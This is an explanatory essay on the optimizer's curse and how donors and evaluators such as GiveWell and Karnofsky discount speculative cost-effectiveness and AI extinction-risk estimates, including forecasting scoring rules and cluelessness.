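Even estimates that are right on average will mislead a donor who acts on the highest of them. Suppose ten charities each save exactly 100 lives per $1 million. An evaluator studies each one and makes an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 50. Some estimates come out too high and some too low, and the evaluator recommends the charity with the highest. That estimate will average 177 lives per $1 million, but the charity will save only 100.

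James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their illustration, quoted in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard error of 1. The option that looks best then falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The curse weakens as the true values move apart, because estimation error is less likely to determine which option looks best. It weakens more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported, since their simulation contained an error. Their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raises the average shortfall from 0.22 to 0.54 for options whose true values lie one standard error apart.

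The problem remains even with good data. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes the same bias in randomized experiments when a company adopts whichever treatment performed best.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes people too optimistic about the option they chose, which may still be a good choice. That is true as long as all the estimates are equally rough, because shrinkage then lowers them all without changing their order, and the top charity is still the best pick.

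When some estimates are rougher than others, the curse also affects which charity is chosen. If nine of the estimates for the ten equally good charities have a standard error of 10 and the tenth has one of 100, the tenth charity will come top about 44% of the time, and its estimate will then be roughly 90 lives too high on average.

In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal ran a larger simulation with 15 "grounded" projects and 15 "speculative" ones. The true effects of all the projects came from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives, but the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the grounded projects and 200 for the speculative ones. Choosing the project with the highest estimate meant choosing a speculative one 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives.

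Smith and Winkler recommend essentially what Karnofsky does, which is to shrink the estimates before ranking them. In titotal's simulation, this meant multiplying the grounded estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2, and it beat both of the other strategies. The multipliers depend on the ratio of the error in the estimates to the spread of the true effects, so a rough estimate does not by itself count against a project. If the true effects of the speculative projects had varied four times as much as those of the grounded ones, both groups would have had the same multiplier. A supporter of extinction research can argue that true effects in that field do vary this widely, because the best work might matter enormously and most of it not at all.

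In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026), titotal turns from charities to threats, modelling 100 possible threats to humanity. Their true probabilities follow a power law, so threats that are ten times as probable are ten times as rare, and the estimates have errors of two orders of magnitude. The threat with the highest estimate typically has an estimated probability of 1% and a true probability of about one in a million, and the median overestimate is a factor of about 60,000. With ten threats, that factor falls to about 1,000. Each additional order of magnitude in the error multiplies the overestimate by about 100.

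Much of this follows from the assumed prior, which gives any single threat one chance in 100,000 of having a true probability above 1%. Anyone who starts with that prior will dismiss almost any argument for a 1% risk. titotal chose a power law because earthquakes, wars and wildfires roughly follow one, but concedes that those data compare large and small events of a single kind, whereas the model compares different kinds of threat. Nobody can check the result, either. Still, the post makes it hard to ignore selection when judging the highest estimates on a list of risks.

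### The missing data

Luke Muehlhauser, in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, thought the solution was "rather straightforward" and proposed choosing a prior and adjusting estimates toward it. Christian Smith, for about two years the main person responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses, disagreed in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). "Wrong-way reduction" is the writer David Chapman's term for a supposed solution that replaces a hard problem with a simple procedure requiring something nobody has. Here, the procedure requires a record of the predicted and measured values of many projects. Smith accepts that Bayesian adjustment may work very well where such a record exists, but most philanthropy has none, so people invent the prior.

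He describes trying to estimate the probability that someone will create a working computer copy of a human brain in his lifetime. He first thinks of one in 10,000, then on reflection one in 100, and compromises on one in 1,000. A prior that comes from the same sort of introspection as the estimate can do little to correct it.

In a comment on Karnofsky's post, David Barry showed how much the choice of prior matters. He took an illustrative cost of $100 per life saved for treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed that it lay at the edge of the best 5% of charities in the field. If the middle 95% of those charities differ by a factor of 10,000, the typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by only a factor of ten, the typical cost is about $260. Barry suspected that this assumption about the spread explained the disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What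 We Can, which took the published estimates more literally.

Karnofsky had already conceded that a donor can rarely make this adjustment by explicit calculation, and he preferred to rely on an intuition that draws on many reference classes at once. Christian Smith finds this odd. He argues that anyone who really has a prior can draw the distribution and do the calculation, and that someone who can't is using ordinary good judgement and should not call it Bayesian.

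One reply is that leaving an estimate unadjusted also requires a prior, namely that a project's value could be anything at all, which nobody believes. Karnofsky points out that seeing the results of even a few actions gives a person some idea of what to expect from the next one. Amodei defends the formula differently. He says he meant it to show that raw estimates mislead, and he doubts that anyone could use it for precise corrections. He compares calculating expected values for complicated social questions to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth, which is valid in principle but useless in practice.

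As titotal notes, ranking causes by gut feeling instead of numbers doesn't avoid the problem, because the donor will still tend to pick the cause they have most overrated. Christian Smith agrees that informal choices can suffer from the optimizer's curse. He recommends evaluating a project with several models, learning more about the subject and funding work that produces early feedback. These steps should reduce the errors, but a donor who picks the top-ranked cause will still tend to pick one that is overrated.

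Sometimes the prior can be estimated from the options being compared. If the errors are independent of the true values, the variance of a set of estimates is the sum of the true variance and the error variance. Suppose that a group of charities has estimates with a standard deviation of 112 lives, and that the sizes of the trials imply errors with a standard deviation of about 50. Subtracting the error variance from the total variance leaves a true standard deviation of about 100. Gelman and his colleagues used a more elaborate version, hierarchical Bayes, in a 2007 paper. But this approach works only if the size of the errors is known, and nobody knows it for extinction research.

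Christian Smith's objection is therefore a strong argument against quoting a precise discount for a speculative project. It does not show that the right discount is zero, and his own advice to be especially sceptical of models outside their tested range implies that some discount is needed.

### GiveWell's adjustments

GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) explains that staff informally adjust each input until it matches what they believe after weighing all the evidence. They do not apply Karnofsky's formula to the final figures.

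GiveWell makes the largest cut in its examples to the estimate for deworming. Follow-ups to a single trial found that treating children for worms raised their adult income by 10% a year. GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect, because nobody has replicated the result and because it seems too large given the small changes in things like years of schooling. For vitamin A supplements, it keeps 74% of the effect that reviewers found across many trials. It makes little or no adjustment to the evidence on seasonal malaria medicine, because the trials were good and their results were consistent.

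Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, proposed a stricter rule, under which GiveWell would simulate the range of possible results for each programme and judge the programme by a figure near the bottom, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell refused, arguing that this would penalize uncertainty twice, once in the inputs and again in the result. It could instead remove the adjustments to the inputs and shrink the final figure toward a prior for each programme, which would be closer to Karnofsky's model. But its staff find it easier to judge which effects of deworming on income are plausible than which cost-effectiveness figures are.

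Staff have not always followed their own method. They estimated how much insecticide resistance reduces the effectiveness of bednets by averaging each country's tests on mosquitoes, although results within many countries ranged from 0% to 100%. The estimated reduction was 59% for Chad and 14% for neighbouring Nigeria, a difference that may have steered money away from Chad. In another model, rotavirus accounted for 36% of child deaths from diarrhoea in one Nigerian state and 2% in the Indian state of Bihar. Taken literally, this made the rotavirus vaccine almost useless against such deaths in Bihar, yet it had cut severe gastroenteritis by 54% in an Indian trial. The more finely staff divide the data, the more likely it is that noise will make some programs look unusually cost-effective.

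GiveWell also decided to publish the 25th and 75th percentiles of its important inputs and of some final results. In one example, it estimates that nets in Uganda have 18 times the value of giving cash, with a range from 7 to 27. It still ranks programmes by the central figure.

titotal doubts that this is enough, because GiveWell seems to examine each programme in isolation and to make no allowance for having picked the winners. The objection is only half right. If every input were what a perfectly calibrated person would believe on the evidence, the final figures would need no further correction, however many programmes GiveWell compared. If the adjustments are too small, the curse comes back, and it favours the programmes with the weakest evidence.

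GiveWell says it does not know whether its adjustments are too small. It never observes the true effect of deworming on income, so it cannot tell whether a cut of 87% is too large or too small, or whether Haber's rule would have been more accurate. It hopes follow-up data will settle some of these questions. Adjusting the inputs also cannot fix a model that leaves out an important effect, so staff ask what experts think of a programme and how the charity has performed before. They have no settled way of weighing the answers.

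These difficulties arise even for programmes that people have studied for years. titotal asks, if the estimated effect of deworming is cut by seven eighths because it relies on a single trial, how large the discount should be for an estimate with no trial behind it. Applying GiveWell's method to AI safety spending would require someone to judge what share of catastrophes $1 billion could plausibly prevent before seeing Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 1%.

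## The case for limiting how much any one argument counts

Shrinking an estimate toward a prior requires a prior, and nobody has a good one for extinction research. In a 2014 essay for GiveWell, Karnofsky defends a rougher method called cluster thinking, which caps the influence of uncertain arguments and can work without a prior.

Karnofsky contrasts this with sequence thinking. A sequence thinker builds one model of the decision, makes a best guess at each quantity in it, and accepts whatever the guesses imply, much as Greaves and MacAskill do for AI safety. A cluster thinker considers the decision from several perspectives and weighs their conclusions. A perspective can be a detailed model or something as crude as "plans like this usually go badly". How much it can count depends on its robustness, which is roughly the chance that its conclusion would stay the same given more information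 and better reasoning. A cluster thinker gives a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty no more weight than an equally shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

### Vaccines or space

In Karnofsky's main example, Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, and Charity B does basic research meant to improve the odds that humans will eventually settle space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each charity saves per dollar and then lowers the estimates.

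| Reason for the discount | Charity A | Charity B |
|---|---|---|
| Understated costs or overstated evidence | 50% | |
| Speculative calculation | | 95% |
| Doubts about the organization's competence | 50% | 75% |
| Experts seem to prefer A | | 80% |
| Charities like A have a better track record | | 95% |
| Share of the estimate left | 1/4 | 1/8,000 |

Even after these large discounts, B comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times A's. Estimates that count people living in space can easily exceed A's by that much. If the donor with $1 million applied the same discounts to bednets and extinction research, the research would still look twice as good on the smallest population estimate, and about 20 billion times as good on Greaves and MacAskill's main one. If the donor also halved the research estimate after each of its four discounts, the research would still look more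 than a billion times as good on the main estimate.

A cluster thinker has the same information, including B's lead after the discounts, but counts that lead only slightly in B's favour because it depends on guesses about when people will settle space and how many will live there. The cluster thinker chooses A because it has a good estimate that is unlikely to be badly wrong, the better organization, the experts' support and the better record for charities of its type.

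Karnofsky stresses that someone can make this choice without settling how likely space settlement is or how much it would be worth, so they need not believe that B is very unlikely to succeed. In the comments, he explains that the limit depends on how certain an argument is. An extremely uncertain argument can matter only a little, a moderately certain one can matter a lot, and a highly certain one can outweigh everything else. Sequence and cluster thinking lead to the same decision in some engineering problems, where every step of a long calculation is well understood.

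Robustness gives people who get off "the train to Crazy Town" a reason they lacked, independent of the calculation, for trusting some expected values and not others. They can say that they reject the argument for seeking infinite value because it is fragile, and that they would reject it just as firmly if the value at stake were smaller.

### Why one model is risky

A single mistake can ruin a long chain of reasoning. Karnofsky's example is Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Hanson lists ten propositions that together support signing up, and gives each a probability of 50–80%. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 0.1% and 11% that all ten hold. If one of the ten really had a probability of one in 100,000, the result would be at least 50,000 times too high. Leaving out a condition that unlikely would cause a similarly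 large error. Karnofsky thinks such errors usually make unusual plans look better than they are, so fixing them tends to lead back toward ordinary behaviour. He calls this "regression to normality", and asks for more robust arguments the stranger their implications are.

In *Effective altruism and common sense*, Vinding makes a related complaint about discussions of an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI quickly makes itself far more capable. He argues that people have analysed the consequences at length but have spent much less effort on whether the starting assumptions are plausible. He wants people to check those assumptions against common sense and data before building on them, though he doesn't say they are wrong.

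A sequence thinker can add a discount for errors, but has to choose it with the same fallible judgement. Karnofsky imagines someone who is drunk and has thought of an excellent reason to jump from a height. The drunk could lower the expected benefit to allow for being drunk, but might well get that wrong too. It is much safer to refuse to do anything so strange until sober. Karnofsky admits that the comparison fits less well for people who reason better than those around them, but adds that it is easy to overestimate this advantage.

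He also cites the practice of successful forecasters, who usually combine several models. If one model gave an answer 10¹⁰ times as large as the others, the system's designers would look for a coding error before concluding that they had found something 10¹⁰ times as important. This is a good reason for suspicion, but forecasters mostly work on questions where the true answers do not differ by that much, whereas the benefits of charitable projects might.

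Another reason to limit the weight of any one argument is that a model cannot include effects nobody has listed. Karnofsky expects most of the good a donation does to come through routes the donor never considered. Expert opinion may give a clue to these effects, because experts have often come across considerations that an outsider has not.

Finally, a limit changes what people try to find out. Sequence thinkers tend to argue about whichever number most affects the model's result, such as the value of settling space, and this is often the number they can learn least about. When a funder caps the weight of fragile arguments, supporters of a speculative project gain little by claiming a larger benefit and a lot by making their case more solid. This partly addresses GiveWell's 2011 worry that charities would compete to announce the biggest numbers.

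### Whose common sense

A donor who falls back on what is normal must decide whose idea of normal to use. In *Common sense as a prior* (2013), Nick Beckstead recommends believing what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if they had the donor's evidence and were trying to be accurate. He would pick these people by signs of trustworthiness that most people accept, such as academic or business success, because the people who impress us personally tend to share our blind spots. As a rough guide, he suggests the top 10% of people with an Ivy League education or its equivalent.

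The donor starts from this group's opinions and departs from them only on evidence that would also change the group's mind. A good test is to try to convince such people, which is harder than beating them in an argument. Beckstead imagines the world's smartest creationist debating an ordinary high-school student who accepts evolution. The student would lose badly but should hardly change his mind, because he knows some people could beat him in a debate arguing either side.

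Beckstead also pays more attention to what people believe than to the reasons they give. For example, villagers in Java treated children's night blindness by dropping the juice of roasted lamb's liver into their eyes. Researchers who watched noticed that the villagers then fed the children the rest of the liver. Liver is rich in vitamin A, which explains why the remedy had lasted, but the villagers did not consider eating it part of the treatment.

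Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, described a case where this approach might fail. Several film studios backed Blu-ray discs because of a copy-protection system that one analyst expected to last ten years. Someone broke it within about a month of the first protected discs' release. Dai suspected that most cryptographers privately thought such systems hopeless, but that the studios' consultants had no reason to say so. Beckstead answered that sensible people would have deferred to the cryptographers had they known what the cryptographers thought. Yudkowsky objected that this made it too easy to choose the right elite after the fact, and that the rule might as well be to make one's best guess about whom to trust. This is the same problem he calls reference class tennis, with experts instead of past cases. Beckstead's advice to choose the signs of trustworthiness in advance makes it harder to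 pick experts to suit a conclusion, but someone still has to choose those signs.

Beckstead argues that following common sense does not mean ignoring the far future. Most sensible people would agree that better education or government today would help later generations deal with their problems. A donor who says "I don't know" about such effects but acts as if they were close to zero is taking a precise and rather unusual position. But this argument supports general improvements more readily than research on one particular danger. Beckstead doubts that the people he considers trustworthy, even if they knew more about effective altruists, would take them seriously enough to justify much confidence in effective altruists' stranger views.

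### Chains and bundles

Christiano (2013), in *Beware brittle arguments*, discusses claims that something usually beneficial is harmful because of a particular side effect. For example, economic growth might lead people to eat more meat or have more accidents. He thinks such claims are usually too weak to outweigh the general pattern, because they depend on several uncertain steps and because good developments tend to encourage one another. This suggests that a cap on an argument's weight is most useful when a detailed story conflicts with a broad regularity.

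Yudkowsky once suggested that faster economic growth might be bad because work on dangerous AI is easier to divide among many researchers than work on safe AI. A critic split the argument into five claims, gave each at most a 50% chance, and put the probability of all five below 1%. Yudkowsky objected that two of the claims were really one, that some were very likely, and that anyone can make a true story look improbable by cutting it into enough steps. A sceptic could have listed everything that "had" to happen before a moon landing and overlooked the ways around each obstacle. The critic replied that the ordinary case for growth did not depend on any one detailed story, so nobody could break it into steps in the same way.

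Both had a point, because leaving out a necessary condition makes a conclusion look too likely, while leaving out another way to reach the same result makes it look too unlikely. Corrections therefore don't always lead back to normality. The tendency Karnofsky described is weakest for broad conclusions that could come true in many ways.

Jonah Sinick explained why relying on many arguments can be safer than relying on one chain of reasoning. Sinick, who trained as a mathematician, used to look for a single strong argument for or against working on AI risk, but his opinion kept changing as new evidence came in. By 2013 he had decided to rely on many weak arguments instead. As an example, he asked whether a quantitative degree raises later earnings. He found six reasons to think so, including that engineers and economists earn more than most graduates, that many of the best-paid jobs require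 quantitative skills, and that conventional wisdom favours such degrees. Each reason has an obvious objection. For example, perhaps more able students choose those subjects and would have earned more anyway.

If each of the six reasons had a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, all six would fail less than 2% of the time. An argument with six steps, each with a 50% chance of being right, would also hold less than 2% of the time. This comparison slightly overstates the strength of the six reasons, since one surviving weak argument does not prove the conclusion. Sinick settled on about 90% confidence, noting that some of the replies overlap.

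### Unproven causes

Sinick's method requires several separate lines of evidence. Peter Wildeford, who then wrote as Peter Hurford, argued in 2013 that speculative causes had little evidence behind them beyond common sense and rough arithmetic. He agreed that the far future matters most and that people can influence it, but doubted that they can do so reliably. Intuitively appealing social programmes often fail when tested, and he saw no reason to expect better of projects that nobody can test. He decided to give to GiveWell's top charities, except when a donation would teach people something about a project's impact.

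Supporters of speculative causes sometimes say that their projects would be worth funding even if their estimates were 1,000 times too high. Wildeford answered with an example from the forecaster Nate Silver. Estimates of the risk in mortgage-backed securities, which are investments built from many home loans, could differ by a factor of 160,000 depending on whether one assumed that defaults were independent or perfectly correlated. That field had far more data than extinction research does, and an error of that size would far exceed the donor's 4,000-fold advantage.

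Wildeford also compared speculative giving to a $2 lottery ticket with a $100 prize and no stated odds. He would find the bet unattractive even if he knew that the chance of winning was between 1 in 150 and 1 in 10. This comparison is less persuasive. The ticket is a good buy if the chance is better than 1 in 50, which covers most of that range. A buyer is right to be wary mainly because lotteries make their money from losing tickets, as a commenter pointed out. Research charities gain from generous estimates too, but they do not profit when the research fails.

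Wildeford distrusts common sense and Beckstead starts from it, but their views are compatible because they compare it with different things. Wildeford compares it with measured results, while Beckstead compares the common sense of many capable people with one person's private reasoning. Someone could consistently trust measurement most, then shared judgement, then one person's argument.

### Where to set the limit

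Robert Wiblin, in a comment on the GiveWell essay, imagined a donor who believes that nothing exists beyond the solar system. The donor gives a charity that promotes space settlement five out of five for possible impact, but ranks it below one that helps people now. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought. The space charity already has the maximum score for impact, so it still ranks lower. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but fails where the most is at stake, so it may improve the typical result while lowering the average.

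Karnofsky replied that an ideal reasoner could rationally leave the decision unchanged after such a discovery. That is hard to accept here, because a well-confirmed discovery about the size of the universe gives no new reason to doubt the charity's work, whereas a mugger who names a bigger reward gives his victim more reason to doubt him. If the charity had any real chance of success before, its expected value has risen enormously.

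Beckstead worried that the method would let several confident but trivial considerations outweigh an uncertain but grave one, such as a possible way of causing a nuclear meltdown. Karnofsky answered that an argument's weight depends on its importance as well as its certainty, and that certainty only sets the maximum weight. This addresses Beckstead's example if the concern about a meltdown is at least moderately well founded. But Karnofsky gave no rule for telling a moderately uncertain argument from an extremely uncertain one, and a donor's verdict on extinction research could depend entirely on that distinction.

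Capped weights can also lead to inconsistent choices. Suppose a donor compares charities X, Y and Z from three equally weighted perspectives, which rank them X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Two of the three perspectives favour X over Y, two favour Y over Z, and two favour Z over X, so a donor who compares the charities in pairs can't rank them consistently. Adding up scores on a fixed scale avoids this problem. GiveWell did something close to this by rating charities roughly from "poor" to "excellent" on several criteria. However, the result still depends on how the donor divides up the perspectives. Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that adding a slight variant of an existing model could shift the combined answer a good deal while providing almost no new information.

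Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought that many of the enormous gaps that seem to call for a cap arise because people estimate the largest plausible benefit for one cause and only the direct benefit for another. For example, the donor's figures count future generations for extinction research but leave out what the children saved by bednets, and their descendants, will do for the future. Shulman expected that if people made the most ambitious case for every cause, the best options would not differ by ten orders of magnitude. Karnofsky agreed that the gaps would narrow but thought it hard to say by how much, because any estimate of bednets' long-run effects is also guesswork.

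### Hidden reasons and shared mistakes

When someone refutes a cluster thinker's argument, the cluster thinker can produce another. Helen Toner observed that this looks very much like rationalization. Karnofsky conceded that he often mistakes cluster thinking for rationalization, and vice versa. He suspects that some intelligent people who give a single unconvincing reason are drawing on many observations they cannot easily put into words, and are naming only one of the weightier ones. Beckstead's remedy is for a cluster thinker who loses one argument to re-examine the rest. This is sound advice, but an outsider cannot check whether anyone follows it.

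Several perspectives may also share the same mistake. Sinick gives the example of an investor considering a start-up. The industry is growing, colleagues like it, impressive people are joining it, and the product looks good, but a bubble could explain all four observations. Supporters of extinction research have this problem if their surveys, estimates and advisers all come from the same small circle. So do sceptics, because "experts are not interested", "it sounds odd" and "no major charity does it" may all result from few people having looked into the subject.

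Even moderate overlap between perspectives limits how much combining them helps. If a hundred estimates each have an error of 10, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error of their average is about 7, compared with 1 if the errors were independent. Adding thousands more estimates would barely reduce it. Karnofsky acknowledged that his simplified formal model exaggerated the benefit of adding perspectives because it assumed they were independent. He thought the best solution was to keep track of how much they overlap, but nobody has the numbers to do that for perspectives like "this sounds odd".

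### The charge of conservatism

A method that favours normal conclusions will often favour the mistakes of its time. A donor considering funding a campaign against the slave trade in 1770 would have found law, custom and most respectable opinion against it. A scientist with a correct but strange theory is in a similar position. Beckstead can reply that he follows trustworthy people's standards of reasoning, which they may fail to apply, and not simply their opinions. But he admits that his approach works less well where people are unwilling to consider arguments carefully, such as in politics and religion, and many moral reforms began as disputes of that sort.

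In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky argues against a more extreme form of deference, which he calls modesty. This is the view that people should not expect to do better than others usually do, because they may be deluding themselves about their ability. After reading economics bloggers, he had come to believe that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. A friend asked how he could claim to know better than the economists who ran it.

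Yudkowsky answered by asking who would have gained from correcting the mistake. Anyone who finds an error in the price of Microsoft shares can make money from it, and thousands of skilled people are looking, so he defers to the market. Nobody outside the Bank of Japan could change its policy, and its governors received no bonus if the economy grew, so a mistake there could persist. Soon afterwards, new leaders at the bank set out to double the money supply. Real output, which had been falling, then grew by 2.3%. He calls the example cherry-picked, and he later found that Nobel laureates had also criticized the old policy, so Beckstead's method might have led him to the same view.

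Yudkowsky also argues that modest reasoners ignore evidence about themselves. Many psychiatric patients have wrongly believed that they had superhuman intelligence. If an actual superintelligent machine considered only past holders of this belief, it would conclude that it was probably a psychiatric patient. It should instead use the more specific evidence about how engineers built it.

By Yudkowsky's test, society could easily neglect extinction research, because future people can't pay for it and hardly anyone profits from noticing the gap. This makes it more plausible that donors have overlooked a good opportunity, but it doesn't make any particular estimate of the benefit more accurate. The test is also easy to abuse. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky warns that sloppy thinkers will blame every expert opinion they dislike on a broken institution. *Book review* (2017), a discussion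 of the book on the blog Bayesian Investor, adds that people who claim to detect such failures should have decent evidence that their judgement is above average.

Perhaps few people hold the view that Yudkowsky attacks. A reader responding to the chapter *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* found his advice fairly obvious and had never met anyone as modest as that view requires. Karnofsky certainly doesn't hold it, since he too thinks that people should defer most on subjects they know little about and can rely more on their own reasoning as they learn.

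Karnofsky even believes that the world needs additional sequence thinking more than it needs additional cluster thinking. A chain of explicit reasoning can lead to ideas that custom and expert opinion would have ruled out, and it lets other people find its faults. He says that he at first resisted several ideas he now considers extremely important, including effective altruists' worries about global catastrophes, because they seemed to rest on naive chains of logic. He had underestimated how much work had gone into them.

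His compromise is to use sequence thinking to discover and develop ideas, and cluster thinking to choose among them. He will also support some new ideas he expects to be partly wrong, if the support helps people test and improve them and does not crowd out better options. A large funder can do this for several causes at once, even if the causes depend on contradictory assumptions. He suggests that someone with much less money might pick only a very small number.

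## The case that neither method yields usable probabilities

Karnofsky would give an uncertain argument a little weight. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should give no weight to current estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that these estimates amount to guesses because they rest on neither past cases nor sound theory.

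Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about public policy. They do not object to extinction forecasts as academic work, and they accept that companies and other private decision makers may find them helpful. They hold governments to a higher standard because they think a state should not restrict people's freedom for reasons those people could reasonably reject. A ban on openly releasing powerful AI models, for instance, would burden many people who see no merit in the estimate behind it. The donor with $1 million does not owe anyone that kind of justification, but if the estimates are as poor as Narayanan and Kapoor think, the donor has reason to distrust them too.

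### Induction, deduction and guesswork

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Using a different set of past drivers might change the answer by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that no reference class is uniquely correct, so the difficulty with AI is one of degree. People have proposed comparing AI with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

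Even plentiful data can leave an estimate very uncertain. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* uses terrorism as an example. Researchers have catalogued over 13,000 attacks across 50 years, and the death tolls follow a power law. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a three-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years. But the data cover about three powers of ten, and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the curve bends down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times too high.

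A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilization, but astronomers can infer the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones. Researchers can use physics and nuclear test data to estimate how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin world agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some forecasters estimate how much computation a human-level system would need by assuming that it must match the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach much shakier than the asteroid model, and it doesn't address whether people could control such a system.

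That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments) spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, a high estimate among the experts was still at least 100 times a low one among the superforecasters.

The wording of the question can matter even more. When researchers asked college graduates for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 2%. When they gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million. At least one of these medians must be wrong by a factor of more than 700. Experts' answers may depend less on the wording, since they have thought about the subject before, but they too usually answer in percentages.

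The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports the philosopher Carissa Véliz's conclusion that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is hard to reconcile with our being clueless. Wide disagreement shows that many forecasters are badly wrong, but not that all are.

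### Track records and rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government should not fall back on trusting people because they have forecast well in the past. An excellent record on elections, they say, would be no reason to believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year. They also argue that, because of how forecasts are scored, a track record cannot reveal a tendency to overestimate rare events.

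Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. This forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it rains and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it stays dry, and scores nearer zero are better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. This forecast's Brier score is 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better.

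The logarithmic and Brier scores penalize overestimates of rare events very lightly. If someone gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance, the event will almost always not happen, and they will lose about 0.01 on the logarithmic score and 0.0001 on the Brier score.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events. In each set, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never gives a probability below 1%. F is the better forecaster, but each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of a better average logarithmic score, or about a trillion for a better average Brier score.

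To see why, let ε be G's minimum, which here is 0.01. It affects only a fraction ε of the events, and on those events F's average advantage is of order ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Over all events, the advantage is therefore of order ε² and ε³ respectively. A single score has a variance of about 0.1, so luck typically moves each average of N scores √(0.1/N) away from its expected value. To distinguish F's advantage from luck, N must be of order 1/ε⁴ (10⁸) for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (10¹²) for the Brier score.

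Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody could detect such a bias from data. Most of the noise arises because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would differ only on the 1% of events where G's minimum matters, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough to detect the bias under either score. Looking only at the events that G rated at 1% would be quicker still. If 300 of them were independent and none happened, G's figure would very probably be too high, since a true 1% chance would produce that result less than 5% of the time.

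But distinguishing a risk of one in 10,000 from one in a million would take tens of thousands of events similar enough to human extinction for forecasting skill to carry over, and no such set of events exists. So Narayanan and Kapoor are right about extinction, though more because of this lack of events than because of the scoring rules.

### Reasons to expect inflated estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then work among others who believe it. Within the smaller AI safety community, a high estimate can be a sign of commitment. Many forecasters have ties to effective altruism and may have worried about extinction before they began forecasting. A few elections would expose forecasters who always favoured incumbents, but there are no similar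 results to correct a shared bias about extinction.

titotal adds what he calls "humility bias". A man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes is asked how likely Yellowstone is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. He does not want to seem overconfident, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons is weaker. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They say an unsure forecaster should therefore report the high end of the plausible range, though they explain in a footnote that, strictly, the forecaster does best by reporting the mean. If the chance is equally likely to be 1%, 0.01% or one in a million, the mean is 0.34%, about 34 times the middle figure. But 0.34% is not inflated, because it is the correct probability for someone with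 those beliefs and the one to use in an expected-value calculation.

They leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should bear the burden of proof. This makes sense in an argument about legitimate government, but a donor looking for the best use of $1 million has to consider errors in both directions. Forecasters might underestimate the risk because, for example, people often assume that the future will resemble the present and may avoid thinking about frightening possibilities.

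### Cluelessness

Philosophers have raised a more general doubt, which applies to bednets as well as extinction research. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves starts with the trivial act of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which children they conceive and therefore everything those children and their descendants do. These effects do not fade with time, and they are unlikely to cancel out. Greaves nevertheless thinks a decision maker can ignore them, because for every story in which helping the lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Such stories therefore do not change which act has the higher expected value.

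The long-run effects of bednets are harder to dismiss. Children who survive malaria will mostly have children of their own, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. If the population does grow, it might strain the environment or speed up innovation. Foreign money for nets might also reduce the pressure on governments to provide health care. These arguments are not symmetrical, and there is no agreed way to weigh them. Greaves calls this "complex cluelessness".

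The effects could matter even if they were small. On the smallest of Greaves and MacAskill's population estimates, the donor's nets would do more harm than good if they raised the chance of extinction by more than about one in 400 billion. It is hard to see how anyone could rule out that much harm, or an equally large benefit.

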